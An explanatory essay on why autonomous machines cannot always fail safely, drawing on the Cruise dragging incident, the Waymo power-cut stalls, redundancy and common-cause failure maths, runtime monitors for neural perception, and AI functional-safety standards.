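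The software got the woman's position wrong. It located impacts using the tracks of nearby objects from just before the collision. She was lying so close to the front of the car that the bodywork hid most of her from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only one raised leg was in view, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore registered a side impact, which it rated as less severe than a frontal one, and selected the pullover.

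The car was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, so it had met the location requirement for the pullover. But a second error, a wrong label for the edge of that lane on the car's map, led the software to reject the position. According to Exponent, a correct map would probably have kept the car still even with the wrong impact location.

Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

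The car stopped dragging her because its wheels were rotating inconsistently, not because it recognised her. Her body resisted the car's movement, one front wheel spun, and the left rear wheel's rotation stopped matching that of the others. The monitoring software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and put the car into a degraded state, which made it stop. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but, as Koopman notes, the response was to slow down gradually, and it took three more seconds. Without this response, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

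Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident, so a fault hypothesis limited to broken sensors and failed computers would not have included it. The car briefly met the three conditions when it was standing still at the edge of the road, and it could have stayed there. The function meant to reduce risk then moved the car out of the best state available to it.

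Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to favour getting out of traffic quickly. He argues that after such a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, is clear, and that a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified.

#### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, says the software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed put after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in front of it. Cruise issued a software update and said that, with it, the car in the 2 October collision "would have remained stationary".

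An earlier version of the filing, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), estimates that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles before the collision, so the company could easily have operated for much longer without discovering the fault.

The recall changed which response the software selects after this kind of impact. Neither filing explains how the new software decides whether the car should stay where it is or pull over after a collision. Even if Cruise fixed this case, an outsider can't tell what the car would have done if the woman had been lying under a rear wheel.

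### Is there always a less bad state?

An engineer might object that these requirements are too strict. Even when no option is safe, some option is less bad than the others, and a well-designed system can take it. On this view, every system has something to fail into, and fail-safe design means finding it. In January 2009, for example, birds disabled both engines of an airliner shortly after it left New York. The captain judged that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The river was not a safe place to land, but it was better than the alternatives.

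The objection is right that designers should plan for such cases. A humanoid that folds up is better than one that topples, and a pump that falls back on a background rate is better than one that stops. But the least bad option is only better than the alternatives, and it is safe only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Koopman makes this point about the minimal risk condition, which he calls "at best, a relative statement". If engineers called any machine that picks its least harmful option "fail-safe", a buyer could not tell from the label how much harm that option might do.

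Choosing the least bad option also takes knowledge, and a failure often removes it. The captain over New York knew his height, his speed and the layout of the city, and his eyes and instruments still worked. Whether the Cruise car should have stayed or pulled over depended on where the woman was, and its software had that wrong. The insulin pump's best dose depends on a reading from the sensor that has failed. A more elaborate procedure for comparing harms would not help when the information it starts from is wrong or missing.

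The harms may also fall on different people. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane protects a pedestrian who may be underneath it but exposes its passengers to a collision from behind. Sensor data can't determine how much risk to one group is acceptable to protect another, so designers decide this when they write the fallback, often for situations they can describe only in outline.

Designers can choose a default that needs little information. "After hitting a person, stay still until someone has looked" requires the car to know only that it may have hit someone. This default would have prevented the car in San Francisco from dragging the woman. It would be wrong for a car stopped on a level crossing with a train approaching, and an exception for level crossings works only if the car's map is right.

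## The failure limit: why no design can always fail safely

More rules and better maps would let a car fail safely in more situations. The claim that no design can cover every situation rests on a short argument:

1. Designers build every fail-safe mechanism around a fault hypothesis.
2. The mechanism has only so much time, energy, control over the machine and spare equipment.
3. Real events can fall outside the fault hypothesis or demand more than the mechanism has.
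4. So for every such mechanism there are failures after which the machine does not reach a safe state.

The argument does not prove that the same failure would defeat every design. A car with two steering motors can cope with a fault that would disable a car with one. Nor does the argument prove that the failures in step 4 are likely. A meteorite could destroy any lift, but that is too unlikely to stop people using lifts. The argument matters in practice only if the failure limit lies within the conditions that the machine will meet in service.

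### Time and distance

Suppose a car detects an obstacle while travelling at speed *v*. During its reaction time *t*, while the computers process the image and the brakes build up force, it covers a distance *v·t*. It then slows at a constant rate *a*. Braking takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/2*a*. The stopping distance is therefore

*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/2*a*

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second, the result depends heavily on the road surface.

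| Road | Braking rate | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 7.5 m | 18.75 m | about 26 m |
| Slippery | 3 m/s² | 7.5 m | 37.5 m | 45 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car stops in time on the dry road. On the slippery road it is still moving at about 9.5 metres per second when it reaches her, even though every part of it is working. A faster computer would not prevent the collision, because with the tyres' grip on that road the car would need 37.5 metres to stop even with no reaction time.

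Driving more slowly helps a lot, since braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 12 metres per second, the car could stop in 30 metres on the slippery road. But the next pedestrian may step out 10 metres ahead, and at any speed above zero there is some distance within which the car cannot stop. The calculation also assumes that the car detects the pedestrian at once, and some failures go undetected for much longer.

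### Inevitable collisions

Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, extended this reasoning to any moving machine among fixed or moving obstacles. A machine is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit something whatever path it takes from there. In symbols, if Γ(*x*) is the set of all paths *η* that the machine can follow from state *x*, and *F* is the set of forbidden states, then *x* is an inevitable collision state when

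for every *η* in Γ(*x*), there is a point *s* ≥ 0 at which *η*(*s*) is in *F*.

If the same car is on the slippery road, 40 metres from a fallen tree that blocks the whole road, it is already in an inevitable collision state, because it needs 45 metres to stop. It will hit the tree almost four seconds later, at about 5.5 metres per second, and no software can prevent the impact. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies the idea to aircraft that cannot hover. If such an aircraft flies into a valley that is too narrow to turn round in and rises at the far end faster than the aircraft can climb, a collision becomes inevitable long before it gets close to the rock face.

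A fail-safe mechanism has to act before the machine enters such a state, so its designers need to know where these states begin, which is hard to work out. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximation methods either are too cautious or fail to give a proper guarantee. The researchers achieved safety for an unlimited time in two special cases but hold that this is not possible in general.

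The problem is worse when a robot moves among people. Fraichard (2015), in *Motion Safety with People*, argues that nobody can guarantee the robot will never collide with a person. A guarantee would have to allow for everything a person might do. Someone who walks at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 1.5 metres after one second and within 15 metres after ten. This region grows until it covers the robot's whole surroundings, and then every state counts as an inevitable collision state and the robot has no permissible move. If the robot works with the probabilities of different movements, it can reduce the risk but not guarantee safety. Fraichard sets aside hardware faults, software bugs and perception errors, so the argument applies even to a robot that works perfectly.

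He recommends a weaker guarantee that designers can meet, namely that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. He calls this passive motion safety, and notes that there would be no collisions if everything that moves obeyed the same rule. The guarantee is useful for a delivery robot on a pavement, but much less useful when the robot is halfway across a road, where standing still is dangerous.

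### Switching to a backup in time

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, lets engineers use complex software without relying on it for safety. It pairs a high-performance controller for normal operation with a simpler, high-assurance controller whose behaviour engineers can verify. A decision module switches to the simpler controller when the main one is about to put the machine into an unsafe state.

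The backup can rescue the machine only from certain states, called the recoverable region. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that predicts the machine's state one control step ahead and switches to the backup if that state lies outside the safe set. The module then waits before switching back, because rapid switching between controllers can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable on its own.

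The weak point is the boundary of the recoverable region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching depends on how well engineers can characterise this boundary. For the braking car, the region contains every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still stop. If engineers calculated the boundary for a dry road, the decision module lets a car at 15 metres per second continue until the obstacle is 26 metres away. On the slippery road, the backup then brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the obstacle at more than 10 metres per second.

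The engineers could always assume a slippery road, but then the car would keep 45 metres clear on dry days too, and that distance would still be too short on ice. Other designs check the main controller's commands while the machine runs and fall back on a stored safe manoeuvre if the check takes too long. Someone has to choose that manoeuvre in advance, again based on assumptions about the conditions.

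### Energy and control

Some limits are physical. A drone flying at its top speed of 12 metres per second into a 15-metre-per-second headwind drifts backwards at 3 metres per second. It cannot return home in that wind, even if its return-home software works correctly.

A machine can run out of energy while standing still. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco trapped dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that some lost power and needed towing. According to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026), Waymo staff and the fire department took several hours to get into the jam and clear the cars. A stationary electric car still draws power for its computers and sensors, so waiting in a queue uses up the energy it needs to leave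 the road. A larger reserve would let it wait longer, but a long enough jam would still drain the battery.

### How many spare computers are enough?

Redundancy has a provable limit. Around 1980, the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied how computers can agree on a value when some of them are faulty and may do anything, including sending different values to different computers. They proved that a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 computers to tolerate *f* faulty ones, which means four computers for one fault and seven for two.

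Three computers are too few to tolerate even one faulty computer. Suppose computer A reads a sensor and sends "stop" or "go" to B and C, which then compare what they received. B receives "stop" from A, but C reports to B that A sent "go". Either C is faulty and misreported A's message, or A is faulty and sent them different values. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must respond the same way. If C is faulty, B must follow A and stop, so B must also stop if A is faulty. By the same reasoning, C must go if it received "go" from A. When A is faulty, the two healthy computers therefore do opposite things.

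A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each tell the others what A reported, and each takes the majority of the three values. If A is faulty, they all hold the same three values and reach the same decision. If B, C or D is faulty, the other two still outvote it.

Three computers can be enough if all the healthy ones receive the same inputs and the device that compares their answers is sound. The flight computers that discard an answer differing from the other two work this way. Fewer computers are also needed if messages carry signatures that a faulty computer cannot forge. But under any of these schemes, a fixed number of computers tolerates only a fixed number of faults.

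### When the assumption about failure is wrong

In 1992 the computer scientist David Powell introduced the term "assumption coverage" for the probability that, when a component fails, it fails in the way the designers assumed. Suppose a robot has two controllers, and each is meant to stop sending commands when it fails so that the other can take over. If a controller does stop in 99% of failures, but in the other 1% sends wrong commands that the robot obeys, the coverage is 99%.

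If the controllers fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. The chance that one of them starts sending wrong commands in that hour is 1 in 500,000, which is 200 times greater. Adding a third controller of the same kind would make the robot less safe. It would reduce the smaller risk, that all the controllers fail, but increase the larger one, because the third controller could also send wrong commands.

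Assumptions about the surroundings have the same effect. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) describe how their company, the assurance firm DNV, analysed an autonomous ferry. They write each safety property as a contract, in which a guarantee holds whenever a list of assumptions is true. The ferry is guaranteed to keep a safe distance from obstacles, assuming, among other things, that its motion planner receives data on all of them. A kayak too low in the water for the sensors to detect would violate that assumption even if no part of the ferry failed. McGeorge and Glomsrud write that the risk would be zero if engineers could be certain that every specification was met. They add that this will not happen in practice, and treat the remaining uncertainties as the sources of risk.

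### Failures with a shared cause

Redundancy calculations usually assume that parts fail independently. Suppose a machine has two emergency braking channels, either of which can stop it, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands.

The beta-factor model corrects this figure for common-cause failures. It assumes that a fraction *β* of each channel's failures come from causes that disable every channel at once, such as a flooded cabinet or a mistake by the technician who serviced them all. If *p* is the failure probability of one channel, then for two channels

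*P*(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *β* is 5%, the shared part is 5 in 100,000, and the independent part adds only about 1 in a million. Joint failure is therefore roughly 50 times more likely than it would be if the failures were independent.

| Channels | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
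| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 20,000 |

The third channel adds almost no protection. The model is crude, since a real shared cause might disable two channels but not the third, and engineers often have to estimate *β* partly by judgement. But even if the true *β* were only 1%, two channels would be about 11 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent.

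*Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices* (Wood, Muhlheim et al., 2013) reviews cases from rockets, airliners, telephone networks and nuclear plants. One is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which flew in June 1996 with two navigation units running identical software. The rocket gained sideways speed faster than its predecessor, and a velocity value grew too large for the space reserved for it in the software. Both units shut down within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. The designers had assumed that a unit would fail because of a random hardware fault, in which case it would have been right to shut it down and use the other.

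Having different people write the software for each channel is an obvious remedy, but the channels may still fail together. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a missile-defence program, which students at two American universities had written separately from the same specification. They ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases two or more versions failed, far more than would be expected if they failed independently. Some programmers had made similar mistakes, apparently because the same parts of the problem were difficult for everyone.

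Students wrote these programs for a single problem, so the size of the effect may differ in industry. Separately written software is still useful, because a vote among versions prevents a failure whenever most of them are right. But the result means that engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two programs to get the chance that both fail.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed and waits for an answer. This is a sensible fallback when a few lights fail.

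Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point. They had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

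The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Still, Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and forced other drivers to swerve around them.

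This could have happened even if every car was working properly. On an ordinary day, the cars' requests for help are mostly unrelated, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. The power cut caused many cars to request help from the same staff at once. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. If each needed half a minute per request, they could answer about 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, delays would be short, but at 200, the queue would grow by about 60 cars every minute. A shared fallback like this can work for hours and then fail quickly when demand exceeds its capacity.

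The next fallback, Waymo's telephone hotline for police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews who need a car moved, was overloaded too. According to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said that the surge in requests had delayed answers on the hotline. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. It also reports that a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four. The agency concedes that its records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut.

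The outage also weakened other parts of the system. Waymo's own facilities lost power, and it began calling cars back to the depot at about 3 pm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also disabled mobile networks, which robotaxis use to reach their remote staff. Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections, so it is unclear how much the loss of the networks contributed. Meanwhile, the city's emergency line received about 40% more calls than on an average day, so the stalled cars were most harmful when the city was least able to deal with them.

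Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and says they worked during smaller outages. As the fleet grew, a single power cut could generate more requests, which brought the system closer to its failure limit even though each car behaved as before. An assessment of one car would not have found that limit. McGeorge and Glomsrud, who use robotaxis as an example, recommend assessing risk separately for the vehicle, the city's transport system and the emergency services. A car waiting at a junction may pose little risk to its passenger but a serious risk to a patient several streets away who needs an ambulance.

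The company has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. These changes should help the system handle larger power cuts. They may be less suited to an earthquake, when traffic lights are out and the roads may also be damaged, so cars have good reason to ask for help. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. In the same report, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for mandatory backup remote operations. A backup centre would add capacity only if it stayed connected to the cars during the disaster.

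### Can engineers make the limit negligible?

Many engineers would accept this limit and still say that systems can be made safe enough that nobody need worry about it. In *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems*, Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2019) write that systems can be made "arbitrarily safe and reliable" with enough resources and time.

Aviation is the best evidence for this view. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration requires any failure condition that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". Its average probability must be no more than one in a billion per flight hour, a risk that passengers can reasonably ignore. No single failure may cause such a condition, however unlikely that failure is. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years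 accumulates 90 million hours. In that time, a failure condition with the maximum permitted probability would have about a 9% chance of occurring at least once across the fleet.

But the figure applies to each failure condition separately. If an aircraft type had 100 such conditions, all at the permitted maximum, the same fleet could expect about nine disasters. Real designs do much better because most conditions are far below the maximum, yet small risks do add up. The figure also depends on the analysts having thought of the failure and modelled it correctly. Statistical methods can't predict errors in software design, so the American guidance deals with those through the rigour of the development process instead of a failure rate. (Demonstrating a rate as low as one in a billion is a separate difficulty.)

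Air France flight 447 had three speed probes, which protected it well against the failure of any one. In June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked more than one at the same time. The autopilot disconnected, the crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. The crew's response was an essential part of the accident, but the redundancy had already failed because it did not protect against a single cause that affected several probes.

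More money cannot always push the failure limit further out either. It can buy a third braking channel, but in the beta-factor example that channel adds almost no protection unless the designers also find and remove shared causes of failure. Jenihhin and colleagues list as one difficulty of autonomous systems their strong dependence on assumptions about surroundings that are often changing and uncertain. Airlines have spent decades making their surroundings predictable, with controlled airspace, inspected runways and trained crews, but the company that owns the delivery robots cannot do the same for a town's pavements. A remote failure limit is therefore a realistic aim for a well-understood machine in controlled surroundings, but much less certain for a new machine on a public street.

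### Machines too light and slow to hurt anyone

A robot vacuum cleaner is a harder case for the argument. One that weighs 4 kilograms and moves at 0.3 metres per second has a kinetic energy, ½*mv*², of 0.18 joules, less than that of an apple falling from a table. A car of 1,500 kilograms at 15 metres per second has almost a million times as much. The vacuum cleaner will not seriously injure anyone by driving into them, whatever combination of faults it suffers.

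It has no failure limit for that hazard, so the objection succeeds. The argument must also assume that the machine can cause serious harm, or allow it, if its fail-safe mechanism does not work. Almost every machine covered by safety standards meets this condition in some way, but "no design can always fail safely" is too strong if it applies to every machine and every hazard.

But low weight and speed remove only one kind of harm. The vacuum cleaner's battery can catch fire, and someone may trip over the machine if it stops at the top of a dark staircase. An insulin pump is light and doesn't move, yet it can kill its user by delivering the wrong dose. A gentle bump from the delivery robot may be harmless to a pedestrian but dangerous to a cyclist riding close to traffic.

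Making a machine lighter or slower, where possible, often improves safety more than adding another fail-safe mechanism, because the machine will hit with less energy even if a sensor or backup computer fails. This usually makes the machine less useful, however. For example, a delivery robot light and slow enough to be harmless in every collision could not carry much shopping.

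## Detecting a failure and handing over to a person

Westinghouse's automatic brake needs no separate detector, because the drop in pressure from a burst hose itself applies the brakes. In most autonomous machines, the fallback starts only if a computer detects that something has gone wrong. Many designs also rely on a person to notice the failure, deal with it, or both.

### Diagnostic coverage

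Engineers rate a machine's automatic self-checks by their diagnostic coverage (DC), the fraction of dangerous failures that the checks detect. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry from the equipment maker, uses it to split the rate of dangerous failures, *λ*, into two parts:

detected = DC · *λ*

undetected = (1 − DC) · *λ*

Suppose the delivery robot's brake controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. A dangerous failure then goes undetected once in a million hours with 90% coverage, and once in 10 million hours with 99% coverage.

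*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) uses made-up figures. It assumes that checks cover 99% of faults at the strictest automotive integrity level, 90% at a middle level and 60% where no special safety requirements apply. It also assumes that the checks themselves fail once in 100,000 hours, as often as the main computers suffer permanent faults.

The IEC 61508 definition of coverage counts only hardware failures. *Fault coverage* (2015), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia, defines a related term as the proportion of faults that can be detected "under given conditions". Analysts estimate coverage by listing the ways a part can fail and working out which of them the checks would catch, so a failure that nobody listed does not lower the figure.

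Detection must also come in time. ISO 26262 uses the term "fault-tolerant time interval" for the shortest time between a fault and the hazardous event it could cause. Detection and response must both fit within that interval. If the robot's camera image freezes and the software takes two seconds to detect this, the robot rolls three metres without a current view of its path.

### A hundred needless stops for each real one

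A monitor that raises the alarm all the time will catch every failure. Most monitors calculate a score and raise the alarm when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms.

False alarms easily outnumber real ones because dangerous events are rare. Suppose a dangerous event occurs once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor detects 99% of such events but gives one false alarm per 100 hours. In 10,000 hours, it will stop the robot needlessly about 100 times and stop it for a real danger about once. With 50 robots in a town, each working ten hours a day, there would be about five needless stops a day and one justified stop every three weeks.

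Whether this is a good bargain depends on what a needless stop costs. Let *H* be the average harm from a dangerous event that nobody stops, and *h* the average harm from a needless stop. If justified stops prevent all the harm, the monitor reduces the total only when

100 · *h* < 0.99 · *H*

A needless stop must therefore do less than about a hundredth of the harm of the event it guards against. This is easy to achieve on a wide pavement but may not be in the middle of a road, where the monitor could make the robot more dangerous.

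False alarms also change how people behave. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues, most participants roughly matched the share of alarms they responded to with the share that had been true. An operator who did this with the robots' monitor would ignore 99 alarms in 100.

### When nothing has broken

Self-checks work best on parts whose output can be compared with an expected value. For example, a controller can compare the torque it commanded from a motor with the torque it measures. It can't make a comparison like this when the robot's neural network doesn't detect the child in a costume, because no part has failed.

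ISO 21448, the companion standard to ISO 26262, covers this kind of hazard. In its terms, the network's weakness with unusual clothing is a functional insufficiency, and the costume that exposes it is a triggering condition. Developers following the standard are expected to look for such combinations, reduce the risk from those they find, and search for unsafe scenarios that are still unknown.

A missed object is especially hard to detect while the robot is moving, because the network produces no output for it that a monitor could examine. Engineers don't have a more reliable system for finding people to check the network against, since they would use such a system as the main one. The network's confidence is also a poor guide, since it can be high when the answer is wrong.

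Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three kinds, which they apply to software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The delivery robot could use all three:

| What the monitor checks | Example of what it should catch |
|---|---|
| Whether the machine is inside its operational design domain | Snow begins to fall |
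| Whether the input resembles the training data | A carnival parade fills the pavement |
| Whether this particular model is likely to fail on this input | A man in a dark coat stands in front of a dark hedge |

Each kind can miss failures that the others are needed to catch. The network may miss the man by the hedge even though he is inside the domain and the training data may include many similar pictures. It may also detect everyone in the parade correctly, although its training data included no parades. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs is therefore only a rough substitute for one that detects wrong answers.

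### Can a machine learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

Researchers call the second task out-of-distribution detection. It is difficult because a detector learns only from familiar examples but must recognise unfamiliar ones of any kind. In 2022 the computer scientist Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no learning method can do this reliably in general. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the result.

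Fang and colleagues count the detection of unfamiliar data as learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, the detector's error approaches the lowest that any detector of the permitted type could achieve. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. The condition fails when the two kinds of data can overlap, since the same picture might then belong to either. In some settings it fails even when they never overlap. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

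Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result but also found conditions under which it does not hold. Any finite set of training pictures leaves gaps. A new picture that falls into a gap might show an ordinary scene missing from the training set or something truly strange, and it is impossible to tell which from the training set alone. However, if the strange pictures always lie at least a fixed distance from the ordinary ones, a method exists that learns to separate them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do reasonably well because real data often have such helpful properties.

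To apply the theorems, a robot's designers need to know how much the things it will meet on the street differ from its training pictures. A detector may reliably flag a flooded pavement, which looks nothing like those pictures. A child in a costume looks much more like an ordinary child, so the guarantee for inputs far from the training data may not apply.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the common practice of building the detector from the classifier it is meant to monitor. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. A standard method, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data, scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a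 cat, so its features for dogs resembled those for cats. Larger models and several popular refinements did not remove the underlying problem.

### How well current monitors work

Recent experiments have measured the trade-off. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for a network that finds road users in lidar data. The monitor uses statistics from inside the network over several successive frames to estimate whether the network has missed something in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead. They tested it on 6,019 frames from 150 recorded drives, including 918 frames in which the network had missed at least one road user.

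| Frames with a missed road user that trigger an alarm | Error-free frames that also trigger one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | 92–95%, depending on the version |

At the 95% setting, the monitor would give roughly 3,900 false alarms and 870 correct ones. It would sound in almost four frames out of five, so a car that stopped at each alarm would hardly move. It still did better than the monitors that Yatbaz and colleagues compared it with. One of those relied on the network's own confidence and did worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects that are easy to find. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an extra signal that needs little computation, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

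*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the internal features of a person detector with those of a general-purpose image model and rejects an image if the two differ too much. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% without a monitor. This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed about 15% of the people in accepted images.

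The figure fell to an average of 34.2% on six kinds of image unlike the training photographs, though several of these, such as cartoons and tattoos, hardly matter to a vehicle. It was 71.4% in rain, snow and fog, so the monitor gave less protection in bad weather, when a vehicle is likely to need it more.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a much better result. Its monitor caught 29 of 31 silent failures of a perception network and gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary driving scenarios. The two misses came from a gap in the rules the monitor checked. By the paper's own calculation, the absence of false alarms in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, or one false alarm in 28 scenarios.

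Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, which gives a monitor something else to check. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests whether the plan matches the reasoning. Of 100 plans, nine were unsafe, and ordinary safety monitors flagged between none and four of them. Nine cases are too few for a reliable detection rate. But in five of them the plan matched the reasoning, so a consistency check could not have detected the danger.

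### What the standards for AI recommend

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report that describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged that June.

The report sorts AI components into three classes. Developers can build and check a Class I component under existing functional safety standards. A Class II component needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report came out. Deep learning models, such as the delivery robot's neural network, are likely to fall into Class II or III. The main exception is that existing standards can apply even to a Class III component if it is so well separated from the safety functions that it cannot affect them.

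TR 5469 also recommends designing the surrounding system to tolerate failures of the AI component. In one arrangement, which resembles the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches to a backup that does not use AI. In another, sometimes called a safety cage, a conventional function limits what the AI component can command. The robot's cage might cap its speed near a kerb whatever the neural network outputs. If the limits are too tight, though, the AI component adds nothing. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and that classifiers often "fail silently" with confident but wrong answers.

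ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440. Its first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. BSI describes the series as a guide for developers who put AI into safety functions and says its scope is unchanged from the original report. The third part gives examples, and the vote on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

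ISO's PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers unsafe behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies" of AI elements, by systematic errors and by random hardware errors. Its coverage of output insufficiencies extends the idea behind ISO 21448 to machine learning. An ISO summary from the draft stage lists data quality, architectural measures, testing and the evidence for a safety argument among the document's subjects.

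PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, a project for a full international standard with general requirements, on 7 October. Carmakers can use the 2024 text now, but its replacement will probably differ.

Shortly before PAS 8800 appeared, Ullrich and colleagues judged that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards in how they handled data and the full product life cycle. They also concluded that formal safety proofs could not yet be expected for such complex systems. The monitors recommended in these documents therefore have to provide some of the assurance that proofs cannot, and the experiments above suggest how much those monitors miss.

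### The driver as a safety measure

When automatic detection is weak, designers often rely on a person, as car standards have long done. ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises, and its controllability, the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that these ratings assume an attentive driver.

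| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general |
| C1 | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| C2 | At least 90% can |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% can |

The rating affects how carefully engineers must work. A failure that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation requires the strictest integrity level, D, if it is rated C3. The level drops to C at C2 and to B at C1. An optimistic assumption about drivers therefore reduces the protection that the machine itself must provide.

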